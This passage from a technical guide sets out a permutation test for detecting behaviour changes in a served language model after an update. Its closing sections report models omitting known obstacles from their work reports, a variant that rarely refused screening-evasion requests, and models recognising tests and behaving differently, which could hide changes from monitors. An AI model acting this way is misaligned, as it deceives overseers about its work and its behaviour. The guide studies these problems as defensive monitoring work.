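The tester first fixes the prompts, the system prompt, the temperature, the maximum reply length and a local copy of the embedding model, so that they stay the same across the update. Leshin and colleagues found that some models return an empty reply when the length limit is too low, so an update that made replies slightly longer could push many of them over the limit and look like a much larger change. Leshin and colleagues also discard any reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A monitor that compares whole replies needs a rule for handling that reasoning too.

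The next choice is $\varepsilon$. The monitor can apply the rule of Ma and colleagues, 0.2 times the median squared distance, to each prompt separately. Let $m_x$ be the median squared distance between replies to prompt $x$ in a pilot round, and let $z_i$ be the embedding of reply $i$. With the cost

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2m_x}$$

and $\varepsilon=0.2$, every prompt gets the same amount of smoothing relative to its normal variation, and prompts with very varied replies do not dominate the sum. The median is zero if a model nearly always gives the same reply, so $m_x$ needs a minimum, such as a tenth of its typical value across prompts.

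The pilot replies should not be reused in the comparison. If the tester computed $m_x$ from the "before" replies, $m_x$ would change whenever a shuffle moved a reply between sides, so the tester would have to recompute it each time, as Song points out.

The whole test then looks like this, where `OT` runs the Sinkhorn algorithm at $\varepsilon=0.2$:

```
for each prompt x:
    m[x] = max(minimum, median squared distance among pilot replies to x)
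    z = embeddings of the 20 + 20 replies to x
    C[x] = squared distances between all pairs in z, divided by 2*m[x]

function total(labels):
    T = 0
    for each prompt x:
        a = replies to x labelled "before"
        b = replies to x labelled "after"
        T = T + OT(C[x],a,b) - OT(C[x],a,a)/2 - OT(C[x],b,b)/2
    return T

observed = total(true labels)
count = 1
repeat B times:
    for each prompt x, shuffle its 40 labels
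    if total(shuffled labels) >= observed - 0.000001:
        count = count + 1
p = count / (B + 1)
```

The small tolerance matters when many replies are identical, because some shuffles should then tie with the observed value. Rounding can leave them just below it, which would make the p-value too small. Both rounds of requests should cover the same range of busy and quiet hours, so that ordinary variation in load is not mistaken for an update.

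Each prompt has 40 replies, which form 780 pairs, so the monitor computes 31,200 distances across the 40 prompts. Every shuffle reuses these distances. The solver accounts for most of the computation. One divergence takes three solver runs, so one value of $T$ takes 120. Computing $T$ for the original data and 999 shuffles takes 120,000 runs, each on a table of only 20 rows and 20 columns.

If an update shifts the replies to every prompt by about 0.43 standard deviations, the test has 80% power to detect it at the 5% level. If only four of the 40 prompts change, their replies have to shift by about 1.4 standard deviations for the same power. These are rough estimates that treat each divergence as a squared difference of means and assume that the replies to any one prompt vary equally in ten directions.

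### Checking every hour

A tester who knows the date of the update needs only one comparison, but users who do not know it have to keep checking. To expect only one false alarm in a year of hourly checks, they need a significance threshold of 1/8,760, which requires at least 8,759 shuffles per check. In this design, that means about 1.05 million solver runs per check, which a GPU that handles many shuffles at once can finish in seconds.

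With 8,759 shuffles, the monitor raises an alarm only if none of them reaches the observed value. Suppose the exact p-value, computed from all possible shuffles, is 1/20,000. There is then a 35% chance that at least one of the 8,759 shuffles reaches the observed value and the monitor misses a change it should have reported. Drawing 87,599 shuffles, and raising an alarm if at most nine reach the observed value, gives the same false alarm rate but lowers the chance of a miss to about 1%. It need not take longer, because the monitor can stop as soon as ten shuffles have reached the observed value. On an unchanged endpoint, the test then needs about 100 shuffles on average.

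The requests cost more than the computation. Hourly checks need seven million replies a year, which would cost about $7,000 at 100 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens. Leshin and colleagues avoid most of this cost by capping replies at around ten tokens where they can. But strict rate limits or slow responses sometimes made a single snapshot take several hours, which would rule out hourly checks.

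A strict threshold on each check also discards evidence about small changes. One alternative is to convert each p-value to the e-value $1/(2\sqrt p)$ and accumulate these in an e-CUSUM detector with a threshold of 8,760. Another is to run a confirmatory test whenever a check gives a p-value of at most 1/438. The monitor immediately collects another 800 replies and compares them with reserved baseline replies at the 5% level. Since 438 × 20 = 8,760, the expected number of false alarms is again one a year, but the hourly check needs only 437 shuffles.

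The table gives the approximate average number of hourly checks each method needs to detect a lasting change. The first column shows how much the change adds to $T$, in standard deviations of $T$ for an unchanged model.

| Increase in $T$ | One strict check | Check with confirmation | Accumulated e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 120 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

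Accumulation is by far the fastest for the smallest change. It is slower for large changes because, with 8,759 shuffles, no single e-value can exceed 46.8, so the product of two is at most 2,190. These figures assume that $T$ is roughly normal and that the checks are independent, so the tester needs a fresh or very large baseline.

After an alarm, Leshin and colleagues use the latest replies as the new baseline. If the alarm was false, those replies are probably an unusual sample, and later ones may differ from them enough to set off another alarm. Collecting new replies for the baseline avoids this. The original baseline is also worth keeping, because changes too small to detect in any single update can add up to a large change over several.

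### Trials with known answers

The easiest way to measure false alarms is to host a model locally and sample it twice with different random seeds. Richter and colleagues tested their audit this way, with 24 runs for each of three models. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in 24 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, so the assurance comes much more from their theorem than from the trial. A thousand runs would measure a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The tester can do this with little computation by storing several hundred replies to each prompt and drawing two groups of 20 at random for each run.

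Random draws from one store of replies are exchangeable by construction, so these runs can reveal mistakes in the code but not problems with the endpoint. To find endpoint problems, the tester needs a live server on which nobody changes the model for several weeks while the load varies as usual. A provider or anyone who rents a server for an open-weight model can arrange this. If the p-values from independent comparisons are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shuffling works. Too many small p-values would mean that ordinary variation in serving violates exchangeability, in which case a threshold of 1/8,760 would not give one false alarm a year. Testing that threshold directly is impractical, because it would take about 26,000 independent checks without a false alarm, or three years of hourly monitoring, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1/8,760.

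To measure power, the tester needs changes small enough for the monitor to miss some of them. Most of the changes Leshin and colleagues made were too large, but their reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 is a good guide to the right size. A useful series would include several smaller reductions in temperature, one or more steps of fine-tuning, an extra sentence in the system prompt, and a second version of the model that answers 5%, 10% or 20% of requests. With 200 trials of each change, the tester could estimate power to within about 7 percentage points. Customers of a closed model can't alter its weights, but they can change the temperature and the system prompt, or switch to an older version the provider still offers.

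Each trial should also compute the energy distance on the same replies and shuffles, which requires no solver runs. If the energy distance detects the changes as often as the transport-based measure does, the transport calculation is unnecessary.

### How large is the change?

With enough replies, even a trivial change gives a tiny p-value. Hung suggests a better measure of size, which here is the excess of $T$ over its average across shuffles. This excess has no natural unit, but the tester could compare it with the results of the trials with deliberate changes and report, for example, that an update moved the replies about as far as lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 does. To compare providers that serve the same model, Leshin and colleagues instead measure each provider's distance from the pooled replies of all the others and divide it by the median of these distances. A ratio of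 2 means that a provider differs from the rest twice as much as the median provider does.

The check that raised the alarm tends to overestimate the size of the change, because chance variation helped it cross the threshold. For example, if a change adds two standard deviations to $T$ and the threshold is 1/8,760, the checks that raise an alarm show an average increase of 4.1 standard deviations, about twice the true value. The tester can avoid this by estimating the size from new replies and from baseline replies held back from that check.

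The estimate also needs a margin of error, which is fairly easy to compute for energy distance. If the calculation leaves out each reply's zero distance to itself, the result is unbiased and, as Leshin and colleagues note, can fall slightly below zero by chance. The tester can average the 40 results, one for each prompt, and compute a standard error from how much they vary. If the 40 prompts are a random sample from their class, the average plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% interval for the whole class. Leaving out these self-distances does not remove the bias of the Sinkhorn divergence, because it is not an average over pairs of replies.

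Most people will find a count of a specific behaviour easier to understand than a transport-based measure. Suppose refusals rise from 3 in 800 replies to 19 in 800, an increase of 2 percentage points. If all 16 extra refusals come from one prompt, the model has clearly changed on that prompt. But the standard error across prompts is also 2 points, so the result gives very little information about prompts outside the test.

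### Which prompts changed, and why?

The tester can also use the shuffles that gave the p-value to identify which prompts changed. For each prompt, the monitor subtracts the average divergence over the shuffles from the observed divergence and divides by the shuffles' standard deviation. It standardises every shuffled divergence in the same way and records the largest of the 40 values in each shuffle. If a prompt's standardised observed value exceeds 95% of these maxima, the tester can report that prompt as changed. The chance of reporting any unchanged prompt is then at most about 5%. Sometimes the total is significant but no prompt exceeds this threshold, which suggests a slight change across many prompts.

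The tester can then read the replies to the flagged prompts, preferably without knowing which came from before the update. An entropic map can help the tester choose which replies to read first.

Old replies can suggest what caused a change in behaviour. When Leshin and colleagues compared several providers of the same model, they could tell which provider was serving an endpoint because each provider's replies were closest to other replies from that provider. A tester could build a similar library of replies from older releases, quantised versions and different temperatures, and look for the closest match to the new behaviour. The library may not include the true cause, though, and the provider usually has to confirm it, as happened in the Parasail case.

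None of this shows whether the change is harmful. A harmless change in tone may affect every prompt, while a new willingness to help with one dangerous task may affect very few. The tester needs to run evaluations aimed at particular risks on the new version, and on the old version too if it is still available, because a stored baseline of ordinary prompts cannot show how the old version would have handled dangerous ones.

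SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such evaluations can find. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several variants of the OpenAI model before its release. With the separate biological filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening, though earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so a monitor that recorded refusals at the public endpoint would have found no problem, even with these prompts.

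### What does silence rule out?

If a monitor raises no alarm, the model may still have changed on prompts outside the test. Suppose the 40 prompts are a random sample of what users ask, and the monitor never misses a change on a prompt it tests. An update that affects 1% of prompts would still affect none of the 40 tested prompts 67% of the time. With 95% confidence, the absence of an alarm rules out only changes that affect more than about 7% of prompts. With 400 prompts, that threshold falls to 0.75%, but the tester has to collect baseline replies to all of them before the update.

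Even a much larger random sample of prompts does not help detect a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Other changes appear only in long tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, in which both new models scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. Short questions that involve no obstacles could not reveal this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns of its own evaluations that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

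A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), in the overview that Mowshowitz quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The true rate may be higher, as the AI publication Transformer points out, because GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did. OpenAI has also warned that a model's written reasoning may not remain readable when it concerns oversight.

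A model's ability to recognise tests could hide a change completely. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not. If it recognises 40% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in 6% of them. An update then doubles the misbehaviour to 20% and raises recognition to 70%. Testers still see 6%, while ordinary users see twice as much misbehaviour. An update that only makes a model better at recognising tests could also cause a false alarm, because its replies to the test prompts could change even though ordinary users see no difference.

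Test awareness is the biggest problem for prompts that probe dangerous or dishonest behaviour. The evidence for it comes from safety evaluations, and a request to summarise a paragraph gives a model much less reason to suspect a test or change its behaviour. For the riskier prompts, the tester could write each request in two versions, one like a standard evaluation and one like a message from a real user, and monitor them separately. If the gap between the two sets of replies widens after an update, the model may have become more sensitive to signs of a test. An unchanged gap doesn't rule this out, because the model may recognise both versions as tests. Prompts from real conversations, used with the users' permission, would be harder to recognise, though a fixed set becomes easier to recognise if it leaks into later training data.
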